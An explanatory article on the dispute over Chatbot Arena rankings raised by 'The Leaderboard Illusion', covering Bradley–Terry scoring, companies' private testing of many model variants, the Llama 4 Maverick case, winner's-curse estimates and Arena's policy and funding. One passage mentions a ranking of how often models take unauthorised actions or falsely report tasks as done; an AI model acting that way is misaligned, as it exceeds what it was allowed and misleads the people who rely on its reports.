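# "The Leaderboard Illusion": how private testing affected Chatbot Arena rankings

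## How does Chatbot Arena rank AI models, and what did the paper allege?

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by the votes of its users. A visitor types a prompt, reads two anonymous answers and picks the better one. From millions of these votes the site computes a score for each model and publishes a leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the site's practices favoured a few large companies and distorted the ranking. The operator, which then called itself LMArena, disputed much of the paper. (Site and operator have both gone by the name Arena since January 2026.)

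### What a voter sees

Each comparison is called a "battle". The platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both before choosing one of four votes: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena votes, explains that the models' names appear only after the vote. Visitors can also choose the models themselves in a separate mode, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes don't count towards the ranking. Some of the revealed names are codenames, because companies also enter models they have not yet released.

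The site asks for a comparison instead of a grade because strangers don't share a grading scale, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the team's own account of its method. By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and 77% of conversations were in English. The average conversation lasted 1.3 turns, so most votes judged a single answer from each model. The team used keywords to filter out conversations that named a model or its maker, since those votes were no longer blind.

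### From university project to industry ranking

The Arena began as a side project of LMSYS, a research group with members at Berkeley, Stanford and other universities. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented the first leaderboard in May 2023, ranking nine openly available models using 4,700 votes collected over about a week. LMSYS's own model, Vicuna-13B, came first. LMSYS added commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost immediately. The Arena had collected more than 3 million votes by spring 2025, and on November 22, 2026, its operator, Arena (2026), reported 9.2 million votes on 427 models.

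Chatbot Arena's influence grew faster than its staff. By early 2024, Chiang and colleagues had written that leading developers widely cited the leaderboard, and a company could use a first-place ranking to promote a new model. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

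Part of the Arena's appeal was that a live vote looked hard to game. Most AI benchmarks are fixed lists of questions with known answers. They are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them, but the questions can leak into a model's training data, a problem called contamination, and a high score may then reflect memorized answers. They also capture little of how people use chatbots, since many real requests have no single right answer. The Arena has no set question list to leak and no answer key, and voters don't know which model wrote the answers they are reading. Chiang and colleagues reported that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. They also devised a statistical check for suspicious voters that compares each person's votes with past votes on the same pairs of models.

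These protections cover the prompt and the vote, but not the decisions a company makes, such as how many versions of a model to enter and which one to release. Much of the later dispute is about those decisions.

### From votes to scores

The simplest ranking would list each model's share of wins. But a model that mostly met weak opponents would then look better than it is. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for estimating strength from paired contests. Each model i gets one number, βi, for its strength, and only the difference between two strengths matters:

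P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi))

If two models are equally strong, each has a probability of one half of winning. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A win over a strong opponent raises a model's estimated strength more than a win over a weak one, because it was less likely. The method can compare two models that have never met if they have faced common opponents.

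The raw β values are small numbers, so the Arena stretches and shifts them until they resemble chess ratings:

Arena score = (400 / ln 10) × β + a constant

The factor is about 174, and it makes a 400-point lead mean odds of 10 to 1. The constant cancels out whenever one compares two models. Written in Arena scores R, the formula becomes:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

For a 50-point lead, 10^(−50/400) is about 0.75, and 1/1.75 gives a 57% chance of winning. For a 100-point lead the chance is 64%. The two figures fit together: 50 points are odds of about 4 to 3, and two such steps multiply to 16 to 9, which is 64%. (The team counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so strictly these are shares of points and not of outright wins.)

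Differences at the top of the table are much smaller. On the November 2026 leaderboard, 34 points separated first place from fifteenth, so the formula predicts that the leader would win only about 55% of battles between the two. A voter who used both models for an afternoon might well not notice a difference that small.

The Arena launched with the Elo system from chess but later switched to Bradley–Terry, which estimates all the models' strengths at once. Elo adjusts ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, who improve and decline, but most released models stay the same. LMSYS's blog post *Chatbot Arena* (December 2023) gives this as a reason for the switch, along with the Arena's full record of battles, steadier scores and more accurate error margins.

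### Why neighbouring ranks are often ties

The Arena estimates each score from a limited number of votes, so it publishes a confidence interval with the score. If the method's assumptions hold, this range probably contains the model's true score. More votes make the range narrower. In one snapshot of the Arena's text leaderboard, a model with 4,273 votes had a margin of ±10 points, one with 20,779 had ±5, and one with 84,375 had ±3.

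The first two of those models, both from Google, scored 1526±10 and 1522±5. The second model's range lies entirely within the first's. If their errors are independent, the gap between them is 4±11 points, so the order could easily be the reverse. A Meta model came third at 1511±6, and the top of its range, 1517, just reaches the ranges of both Google models. Fourth was an Anthropic model at 1507±6. Its range ends at 1513, below both Google models' ranges, so it could plausibly rank no higher than third.

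Arena now shows this information as a "rank spread" beside the plain rank. The spread was 1–3 for both Google models, 1–8 for the Meta model and 3–10 for the Anthropic one. The more generous rule that Chiang and colleagues described in 2024 gave each model the best rank its interval allowed. This made a model unlikely to rank lower than it deserved, but did not guard against it ranking too high.

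These margins cover the luck of the vote. They make no allowance for how a company chose the model that it released.

### What the method needs in order to work

Singh and colleagues build much of their criticism on three conditions.

The first is unbiased sampling, which means the results behind a score must fairly represent how the model performs. Pairs of models don't have to meet equally often. Chiang and colleagues deliberately showed closely matched pairs more often, since those are the hardest to separate, and gave each vote from a frequent pair less weight to compensate. Bias arises when the results influence which scores the public sees.

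The comparisons must also take place under stable conditions. If A beats B at chess, and B beats C at chess and tennis, we can guess that A would beat C at chess, but we don't know how well A plays tennis. On the Arena, the "game" is whatever users ask, which changes over the years.

Finally, a chain of battles must connect all the models. If two groups of models had never faced each other, adding 100 points to every score in one group would fit the votes equally well, so there would be no way to tell from the votes how the groups compare. There would also be a problem if one group won every battle against the other, because the best-fitting gap between them would be infinite. To avoid both problems, each group must have at least one win over the other, however the models are divided in two.

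LMSYS had run into problems with the last two conditions well before the paper. In the December 2023 post, it reported that the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that implies the March version would win about 57% of battles between them. The Arena had stopped showing the March version when the June one replaced it. LMSYS considered that users might really prefer the older version, that the mix of users might have changed, or that the comparison might be unfair because the older version had never faced the newest models. It put the older version back into battles, and after 1,000 new votes the model was still doing well. The old score seems to have been sound in this case, but LMSYS had to collect new votes to check it.

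### The paper and its charges

*The Leaderboard Illusion* has thirteen authors. Eight worked at Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models for businesses, or at its research arm, Cohere Labs. The others were at Princeton, Stanford, MIT, the universities of Waterloo and Washington, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The authors released the paper at the end of April 2025, revised it in May, and later presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The May abstract names Meta as the company that tested 27 private variants (unreleased versions under codenames) and gives Google's and OpenAI's shares of the data. The conference abstract gives the same numbers but replaces the company names with "one provider" and "the top two providers" (a provider is any company or group that supplies models).

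The study covers about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers, over a stated period of January 2024 to April 2025. It draws on several sources of very different sizes:

- Nearly all the battles come from records that the Arena's operators had released. These reach back to April 2023, and most contain only the names of the two models, the winner and some labels, without the conversation.
- A history of the public leaderboard, with 14,300 entries, supplies the 243 models and the stated period.
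- LMArena had given Cohere about 43,700 full conversations involving Cohere's own models, and Cohere had also logged the prompts that the Arena sent to those models.
- The authors collected 5,864 battles themselves by running an automated script on the site between January and March 2025. The count of private variants depends on this small sample, because the released records leave out battles with unreleased models.

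The authors do not object to ranking models by popular vote. In their conference slides Singh and colleagues call large-scale evaluation by users a potentially valuable signal when someone does it right. They make four charges against the way the Arena did it:

- A few providers could test many private variants at once and make public only the score of the best one.
- Makers of proprietary models (those whose parameters they keep to themselves) received far more of the Arena's prompts and votes than makers of open models did.
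- Providers can use this data to raise their models' results on Arena-style prompts without making the models better in general.
- The Arena retired many models without announcing it, open models more often than proprietary ones, and this made the rankings less reliable.

### What each side had at stake

Cohere competes on the leaderboard that its researchers were criticising. It had entered several models since March 2024, and Singh and colleagues say the study grew out of that experience. While submitting a model called Aya Expanse in October 2024, they noticed that the Arena seemed to show it much less often than proprietary models. They asked the organisers about this in November and learned during those talks that some providers were privately testing several variants. Singh and colleagues say that a policy the Arena published in December committed it to a consistent sampling rate (the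 share of battles in which a model appears), and they believe their questions partly prompted the policy. They continued to see unequal rates and many codenamed models, and began a systematic audit.

The Decoder, an AI news site, pointed out that the criticised practices may have put Cohere itself at a disadvantage. Willison called the paper "quite a salty" one but shared its main concern. "The Leaderboard Illusion" credits the organisers with a great deal of work for a small team, and suggests that some of the problems built up gradually through concessions to large providers.

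LMArena had more to lose, because a place on its leaderboard is worth little unless the public trusts its evaluations. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it describes its mission as "truthful and scientific evaluation of models". The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported that the volunteer project had become a for-profit startup the month before the outlet's article on the dispute. LMArena now earns money by selling evaluations to the makers of models, among others. Even before that change, it needed the large companies to keep supplying their newest models, which attract the people who vote. It could therefore lose visitors if its rules annoyed Google or OpenAI, but it could also lose credibility by pleasing them too much.

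Cohere's position gave the authors evidence that a disinterested outsider would have lacked, namely the prompts sent to its models and the conversations LMArena had shared. It also makes part of the study hard to check, because Cohere's logs are private and only LMArena has the complete record of battles. Anyone can recompute the figures that come from the public leaderboard history.

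## Who tested models in private, and under what rules?

Singh and colleagues counted private variants using 5,864 battles that they recorded with their own script between January and March 2025. They asked the codenamed models who had made them, and attributed a model to a company if its answers to several prompts gave the same company.

### How many variants the audit found

On the main leaderboard they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. All of Meta's turned up in March, just before it released its Llama 4 models. A further 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for models that can read images bring Meta's total to 43. The startup Reka had one variant, and academic labs had none. Cohere had four, all of them part of the authors' own experiments, and had never tested a model privately before. Most of Google's variants were versions of Gemini, its proprietary model.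 (Cohere Labs corrected the Google figures after the paper came out, as Hemmadi (2025), in *Tech firms are gaming the most popular ranking of AI models*, reported.)

The true numbers are probably higher. "The Leaderboard Illusion" did not count variants on the Arena's coding leaderboards, and its sample was small. If the battles were spread evenly over the 13 weeks, the script recorded about 450 a week, so a variant that appeared in 1% of battles for one week would have been in only four or five of the recorded battles. The script could easily have missed a variant that appeared less often.

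The comparison between companies is less certain. The script happened to run just before the Llama 4 launch, which may be the main reason Meta leads the list. Singh and colleagues say they probably undercounted companies with fewer launches in those months.

A model's answer about who made it is also weak evidence, since models are trained partly on text generated by other models and their answers sometimes name the wrong company. The researchers left 14 models unidentified. They published the codenames with their guesses and invited providers to correct the guesses.

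The best support for the count of 27 Meta variants is that LMArena, which knows the real figure, did not dispute it when listing several factual errors in the paper. LMArena had even planned a special rule for cases where more than ten models were in private testing at once. It also said that since January 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including vision models, which was two to three times as many as "labs like xAI/OpenAI". That would be three or four each for xAI and OpenAI, which fits poorly with the paper's introduction, which lists OpenAI among the companies that gained most from extensive private testing.

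Singh and colleagues suspect that companies were privately testing several variants at once before the period their data covers. In November 2024, an experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on the 14th, a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and another version of Gemini took the lead on the 21st. They think a company is unlikely to lead the leaderboard twice in one week unless it is testing several variants at once. That is plausible, but two successive versions of one model, each tested once, could also produce this pattern.

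### The Llama 4 case

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and one of the new models, Maverick, reached second place on the leaderboard. The version on the leaderboard, labeled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", differed from the Maverick that people could download.

LMArena responded with a statement, which Willison (2025) reprinted on April 8. LMArena wrote that Meta had interpreted the Arena's policy in a way it did not expect from providers, and that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released the results of more than 2,000 battles to the public, and promised to add the downloadable version of Maverick to the Arena and update its rules.

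LMArena puts most of the blame on Meta, but LMArena itself decided to list the experimental Maverick, and its rules already seemed to exclude the model. The policy that LMSYS (2024) had published a year earlier limited the public leaderboard to models that other people could use, whether by downloading the weights (the model's parameters), through an API (a connection for other software) or as a service. LMArena wrote in its reply to the paper that it had always published results only for publicly available models, but the experimental Maverick was an exception.

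The case involves two problems that need different remedies. If Meta had tested 27 variants and released the winner to everyone, users would have got the same model that voters had ranked, though its score would probably have been somewhat too high. New votes after the release would gradually have corrected the score.

Suppose Meta had tested only one variant and then released a different model under a similar name. The variant's score could be accurate and still mislead anyone who downloaded the released model. More votes would not help, because they would only measure the tested variant more precisely. The operator has to check that the listed model and the released one are the same, and Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed this.

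### Was the testing "undisclosed"?

Singh and colleagues call the Arena's policy on private testing "undisclosed" and "unstated". LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 1, 2024.

LMArena is right about a good deal of this. In a version of the policy last updated on May 31, 2024, LMSYS described the whole procedure:

- A provider could enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label.
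- The model stayed on the site until its rating was stable or the provider withdrew it.
- LMSYS then sent the result privately to the provider and took the model off the site.

Willison (2024) had already quoted the rule on anonymous testing on April 30 of that year, so anyone who read the policy could have known that companies were testing models under false names. They could also have known that the public would not see the scores of models that companies decided not to release.

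The low-scoring variants had never been on the leaderboard, so the paper's frequent use of the word "retract" can mislead readers into thinking that companies took down scores already listed there.

Anyone who looked could learn about private testing, but the 2024 policy does not mention testing several variants of a model at the same time. A reader would probably have imagined a company trying out its next model shortly before launch, not choosing among 27 candidates. Singh and colleagues cite a later version, from December 2024, and say that parallel testing was not official policy there either. LMArena more or less conceded the point when it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants. That statement appears in a version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* from about June 2025, after the paper had criticised the practice.

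It is harder to establish whether the arrangement favoured certain companies. LMArena says that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that larger labs submit more models because they develop more. That could explain why academic labs, which have fewer finished models to choose from, tested none in private. Singh and colleagues infer instead that only some providers knew private testing was an option.

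Cohere's experience partly supports "The Leaderboard Illusion". The company learned of private testing only in November 2024, eight months after it entered its first model, and the nine private tests that LMArena cites in its defence all came after that. Still, this doesn't show that LMArena told Meta or Google about the option and kept it from others, because Meta and Google may have asked about it.

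### What the authors demanded, and what changed

Singh and colleagues would allow private testing to continue. They accept that it lets users try models in development and lets companies keep their plans secret until launch. But they ask for every score to be published permanently and for a strict limit on the number of variants, for example three at a time. They want the limit to apply to each provider as a whole, because if each type or size of model had its own limit, outsiders could not check what a company was running behind its API.

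LMArena defends the selection itself. In a post that Hemmadi quoted, it said that pre-release testing helps providers find the variant the community likes best and doesn't bias the leaderboard. Arena now adds that companies test many variations in private anyway, and that it opens this process to everyone. This is only partly true, because users see the answers but not the scores. A better argument against the paper's proposal for full publication is that companies might stop bringing unfinished models to the site if every poor result became public, which would leave users with fewer models to try.

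The current rules are in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. They compare with the demands as follows.

| Issue | What Singh and colleagues asked for | Current rule at Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of private variants | Publish them all, permanently | Only the provider receives them |
| Number of variants at once | A public limit, such as three per provider | Several allowed, with no fixed number |
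| Number tested before a launch | The provider discloses it | No such duty |
| Withdrawing a model | Not after submission | Allowed for unreleased models, but not for public ones |

Arena has thus met none of these demands for unreleased models. It has accepted part of the principle for public models, in that neither side can stop a test once it has begun and Arena publishes the score.

The one numerical limit on private testing applies to the site as a whole. At least 20% of battles must be between public models only, so unreleased models can appear in up to 80%. Every battle must also include at least one public model. No rule prevents a single company from supplying most of the unreleased models.

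Arena has added two other protections, the first of which is a warning label. Before the dispute, LMArena would announce a privately tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, including votes cast during testing. The published score could therefore be based on the same votes that had helped the company choose the model. In its reply, LMArena promised that if more than ten models had been tested in parallel, it would mark such scores "provisional" until it had collected another 2,000 votes after release.

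Arena introduced a broader but vaguer rule on September 18, 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The rule applies to any model that was first tested anonymously, however many variants were tested with it. The model's score is labeled "preliminary" until it has "enough" fresh votes, but neither the changelog nor the policy specifies a number. The label also doesn't show how many variants the company tested.

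Arena also does not state that it removes the earlier votes from the score once the label is gone. It can do so. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, using only votes from July 1 onwards. If it did the same for every privately tested model, the published score would exclude the votes used to select the winner.

The other protection addresses the Llama 4 problem. A company can now put a model on the leaderboard shortly before its general release, under these conditions:

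- It offers the model in the Arena's direct chat, where users can choose it by name.
- It publicly commits to a general release within two weeks of the score's appearance.
- It confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.
- It keeps the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

Arena removes the model if the company misses the deadline or releases something different. The company can return only after a new evaluation.

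These conditions would catch a case like Maverick's if the company had used this early-release route, the only one for which Arena asks for written confirmation. A company can also test a model anonymously, release it normally and then appear on the leaderboard without having to state that the tested and released models are the same. The preliminary label and fresh votes offer some protection, provided the fresh votes come from the version the public uses.

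Arena may have closed one smaller gap during 2026. The April 30 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed a provider to choose a system prompt for its public model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that shapes the model's answers, so a company could have tuned its entry for the voters without changing the model. Arena has since removed that permission from the text but has not added a ban.

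### A ranking that sells tests to the companies it ranks

Limiting private variants might now also cost Arena money. In 2024, LMSYS wrote that the project was funded entirely by unconditional gifts of money, cloud credits and API credits. Within two years, it had become a fast-growing business.

Investors put $100 million into the new company in May 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In September it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives model makers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with the Arena's users. Its chief executive and co-founder announced that its annualised revenue (recent income projected over a full year) had passed $100 million by June 2026 (Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*). This income depends on how much customers use the service and, as the chief executive acknowledges, is not recurring (Constantin, 2026, in *Arena,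 the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

Reuters reported in January 2026 that LMArena had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In October the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. The venture firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led that round, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The other investors include Andreessen Horowitz and the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell.

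TechCrunch (2026) asked, in the description of a podcast with the founders, how they could build a neutral benchmark when the companies they rank are also their backers. "Backers" is imprecise, because the leading AI labs are customers and none of them appears in the investor lists from SiliconANGLE and HedgeCo.Net.

In *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, the investment-research firm Sacra is concerned that the same labs pay for private tests and compete on the public leaderboard. It counts more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 publicly ranked models. Sacra thinks the labs' dual role can damage trust even if the scoring is sound, and that Arena could then lose both its voters and its paying customers.

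Arena answers that its business depends on being neutral. Angelopoulos describes the platform as "free and independent" and says it works with labs "transparently and openly". When Arena announced the October funding, it argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use and behaves as people expect, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT Home (IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). At the same time, it launched a ranking of how often models, including its customers' models, take unauthorised actions or falsely report that a task is done.

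This argument has some merit. A lab that pays to learn which variant users prefer wants an accurate answer, and because the votes are blind, it has no obvious way to buy a better score. But a lab also wants to rank high on the public leaderboard, and it benefits there from testing many variants and withholding the weaker scores. If Arena charges for those tests, it earns more when labs run more of them, so it has a reason not to limit them. Outsiders can inspect the ranking code, but they cannot check how many variants a customer tested or how the unpublished ones scored.

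## How much can publishing only the best variant raise a score?

Only the provider sees a private variant's score, so outsiders have to estimate how much a company gained by publishing the highest one. Singh and colleagues first estimated a gain of about 100 points and later about 50, while LMArena estimated about 11. Much of the difference arises because LMArena simulated identical copies of one model, while Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differed in strength.

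### Why the winner's score tends to be too high

A measured Arena score is the model's true strength plus some luck. With a limited number of votes, a model may happen to get prompts that suit it, or voters who like its style. If a company tests one model and publishes the score whatever it is, good and bad luck are equally likely, and the score is right on average.

When a company publishes the highest of several scores, that score is too high on average, even if each variant's own score is right on average. Suppose the company tests two identical variants, and each score is equally likely to be 6 points too high or 6 points too low by chance. In three of the four equally likely outcomes, at least one score is too high, so the company publishes a score that is 6 points too high. In the fourth, both scores are too low, so the published score is 6 points too low. The average error is (3 ×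 6 − 6)/4, or 3 points too high. This excess is called the winner's curse.

The gain grows with the number of variants, because with more variants it is more likely that at least one was very lucky. Singh and colleagues give a general proof in an appendix that the highest of N independent scores is, on average, higher than a single score. If F(x) is the probability that one score falls below x, the probability that all N fall below x is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1. The proof doesn't establish how much higher the highest score is.

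### Fifty copies of one model

The size of the winner's curse depends on how noisy the scores are. For battles between evenly matched models, Singh and colleagues give this formula for the standard error, the typical size of the luck in a score after n votes:

standard error ≈ 347.4 / √n

The standard error after n votes is 2/√n on the Bradley–Terry scale, which converts to about 6.3 Arena points for 3,000 votes. The formula fits the Arena's own margins fairly well. For one model with 4,273 votes, it implies a 95% margin of about ±10 points, the same as the Arena published.

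Suppose a company tests 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues estimate the winner's curse as σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard error and N is the number of variants, which gives 17.7 points. This approximation is too high when N is as small as 50. The exact expected maximum of 50 draws from a normal distribution is 2.25 standard errors above the mean, not the 2.80 that the formula gives, so the winner's curse is about 14 points.

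LMArena got its figure of 11 by a different method, described in its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*. It set up a simulation using real Arena data, entered identical submissions and estimated their Bradley–Terry scores. The result may be a little below 14 because real votes include ties, which make results less variable. In the note's scaling law, as in the paper's formula, the bias grows with the logarithm of the number of variants and shrinks as the number of battles increases.

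So the sides roughly agree about identical variants. The note's description of the resulting differences as "negligible" is harder to accept, because 11 to 14 points would be worth about five places on a leaderboard where 34 points cover the top fifteen models.

### Fifty different variants

A company tests variants that differ, for example in their training data or settings, to find out which is best, so it has little reason to test 50 copies of the same model. Singh and colleagues therefore also consider variants whose true strengths follow a normal distribution. In their example the standard deviation is 20 points, so about two thirds of the variants are within 20 points of the average.

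The measured scores then vary both because the variants differ and because of luck. The two variances add up to 20² + 6.3², or about 440, so the standard deviation of the measured scores is about 21 points. The best of 50 scores should be 2.25 standard deviations, or about 47 points, above the average variant.

Neither the paper nor LMArena's reply divides this gain into strength and luck, but the same model can be used to do so. If both follow normal distributions, each contributes to the winner's lead in proportion to its share of the variance. True strength accounts for 400 of the total variance of 440, or 91%, so about 43 of the 47 points are real strength with Arena voters and about 4 are luck (the winner's curse). The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of variants, with 3,000 votes each.

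| Variants tested | Identical variants: winner's curse | Different variants: total gain | Of which real strength | Of which winner's curse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 points | 18 points | 16 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 32 points | 29 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 42 points | 38 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 47 points | 43 points | 4 points |

Luck matters less when the variants differ in strength, because the one with the top score is usually one of the strongest. Noise in the votes also does little to worsen the company's choice. If the company could see the variants' true strengths, it would pick one about 45 points above the average, only 2 points stronger than the one it picks by score.

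In practice the gain is probably smaller than 43 points. That figure compares the top-scoring variant with one picked at random, but a company that couldn't test variants on the Arena would choose one using its own tests. If those tests predict Arena votes at all, the company would get part of the gain anyway.

Singh and colleagues give "about 56" points for the same example. They used the looser approximation and seem to have left out the noise, since their full formula gives about 59. They also call the whole gain bias, though they acknowledge in the appendix that the variants differ in real quality. Bias usually means the average difference between a score and the true strength of the model it belongs to, which is only about 4 points here.

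### What fresh votes correct

LMArena argues that the bias "quickly goes to zero" because the Arena keeps collecting votes from new users. Those votes were not used to choose the winner, so luck is as likely to hurt it as to help it, and they do remove the 4 points of winner's curse.

Singh and colleagues argue that the gain remains however many votes the Arena collects. They are also right, but only about the other 43 points, which remain because Arena voters really do prefer the winning variant to the average one.

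*Feedback on Figure 7* makes a similar distinction. It says the paper confuses choosing between different models with chance, and that helping to select the best model is "part of a benchmark's job". That is a good answer to the claim that the score is wrong, but it doesn't settle whether the competition is fair. Suppose two companies have equally good sets of 50 variants, but one can test them all on the Arena while the other has to pick at random. The first company's model will be about 43 points stronger on average and should win 56% of battles against the other's. Once fresh votes come in, its score will accurately reflect that advantage, even though the companies were equally good at building models.

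Singh and colleagues simulate a starker case, in which one company's models are weaker on average than another's. When the first company tests several models and publishes the best, while the second submits only one, the first company ends up ahead. This misleads people who read the leaderboard as a ranking of the companies' abilities, though not necessarily people choosing between the two released models. How unfair it is depends on whether the second company could also have tested several variants, and the evidence about who knew of that option is mixed.

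The effect of private testing on users also depends on whether Arena votes reflect overall quality. If they do, private testing leads companies to release better models. But if voters tend to reward a pleasant style, a company choosing among 50 variants will pick the one with the most pleasing style, and the 43 points may be of little use to someone who needs working code. The experimental Llama 4 model, which Meta had customized for human preference, is a real example of this concern.

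The part of a winning variant's score that came from luck disappears at once only if the operator discards the votes that the company used to choose the variant. If the operator adds new votes to the old ones, that part shrinks gradually. A score that is 4 points too high by luck after 3,000 test votes will still be about 2 points too high after 3,000 new votes, and about 1 point too high after 9,000. With 50 identical variants, the initial excess of 14 points would fall to 7 and then to about 3.5.

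An operator could reasonably keep the old votes for a while. A score from 2,000 fresh votes alone has a margin of about ±15 points. Adding the 3,000 old votes narrows this to about ±10, and in the example with different variants, luck then adds less than 3 points to the score. The trade-off would be worse if the variants were nearly identical.

### How the 100-point estimate shrank

For the paper's best-known estimate, Singh and colleagues simulated the scores of model variants without simulating any battles. They drew the scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200 and recorded the highest. They did this 100 times for each number of variants from 1 to 50 and averaged the results. The first version of the paper reported a gain of about 100 points.

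LMArena objected that the simulation did not use the Bradley–Terry model and that the chosen variance determined the result. The second objection is stronger, because a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires the variants' true strengths to have a spread of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a spread of only about 27. Singh and colleagues don't explain how they chose the spread, so the simulation illustrates how selection works but doesn't measure what any company gained.

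The revised paper's appendix gives the lower figure, 50 points for 20 variants, but the summary of findings that opens the section on private testing still gives about 100 points for 10 variants. The appendix's figure is the better one to quote, with a note that it rests on an assumed spread.

LMArena's comparison is also flawed. *Feedback on Figure 7* describes the true effect as an order of magnitude smaller than the claimed one, but it compares identical copies of a model with variants that differ. If the true scores of a company's variants have a standard deviation of 27 points, publishing the best of 20 raises the company's expected score by about 50 points, and nearly all of that gain reflects voters' real preference for that variant.

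### The tests with Aya Vision

Singh and colleagues also tested the strategy on the real Chatbot Arena. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that can read images, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied that the paper had left out the confidence intervals. It gave the scores as 1069±27 and 1054 (about ±20), though its second score differs slightly from the paper's. That makes the gap about 15±34 points, which chance could easily produce. With margins this wide, two identical copies should typically score about 14 points apart, very close to the gap observed.

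LMArena is right that the gap doesn't show that the copies performed differently, and nobody claimed it did. But best-of-N selection turns chance gaps like this one into higher published scores. With only two copies and this much noise, a company that published the higher score would overstate its model's strength by about 7 points on average. The wide margins of error suggest that the copies had only about 600 to 1,200 votes each. With 3,000 votes each, the overstatement would be less than 4 points.

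The second test used two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on some of Cohere's internal benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. LMArena's reply gives no margins of error for this pair. If they were similar to the smaller model's, the gap was about 38±34 points, so the variants probably did differ, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Singh and colleagues call this the realistic case, but it is only one pair, and the winner scored only 19 points above the average of the two.

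### Independent estimates

The calculations above assume that each variant's luck is independent of the others'. This seems to hold on the Arena. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) analysed 135,632 public Arena battles among 52 models. For five pairs of models from the same company, the correlation between the errors in their scores was close to zero (−0.05 to −0.02), partly because each model fights its own battles. The assumption would be poor for a fixed benchmark, where all variants answer the same questions and closely related models tend to make the same mistakes. On the Arena, each additional variant therefore gives a company almost a full extra chance to be lucky.

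Yang and Chen also tested which gaps between neighbouring top models would remain convincing if the higher-ranked model were the best of 27 private variants. Most of the gaps were too small to be convincing even without selection. The gap between first and second place passed an ordinary significance test but not one that allowed for 27 variants. Both models came from the same company, so this result is weak evidence about competition between companies. One gap further down remained significant after every correction. The experimental Llama 4 model was in the top ten, but its lead over the next model was also small enough to be due to chance. Yang and Chen did not reproduce the Arena's full ranking procedure, so these results are only a rough guide to the official leaderboard.

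Companies can benefit from luck even without private testing. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied companies that submit several copies of a model and let all the scores become public. Each copy gives the company another chance at first place. They proved that submitting copies can help when a model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning, even if voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. In simulations based on Arena data, adding one or a few copies substantially improved the rank of some models.

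Publishing every private score, as the critics demand, would therefore not fully solve the problem. Hays and colleagues suggest that each company also rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, the models involved all receive the lowest score among them. A lucky copy that the company ranked second could then not finish ahead of the copy it ranked first.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched 57,477 Arena votes for the most influential ones. Removing just two of these swapped first and second place, held by two versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below 40th, and such upsets have an unusually large effect on a Bradley–Terry score.

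The result mainly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were nearly tied. Huang and colleagues looked for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, but removing two at random would hardly matter. Similarly, removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team in the same kind of ranking.

The Arena's "rank spread" is meant to show such near-ties, but it may be too narrow. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) applied a stricter method to 45 models in a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes. Its ranges matched the Arena's for about half of the models and were wider for the rest.

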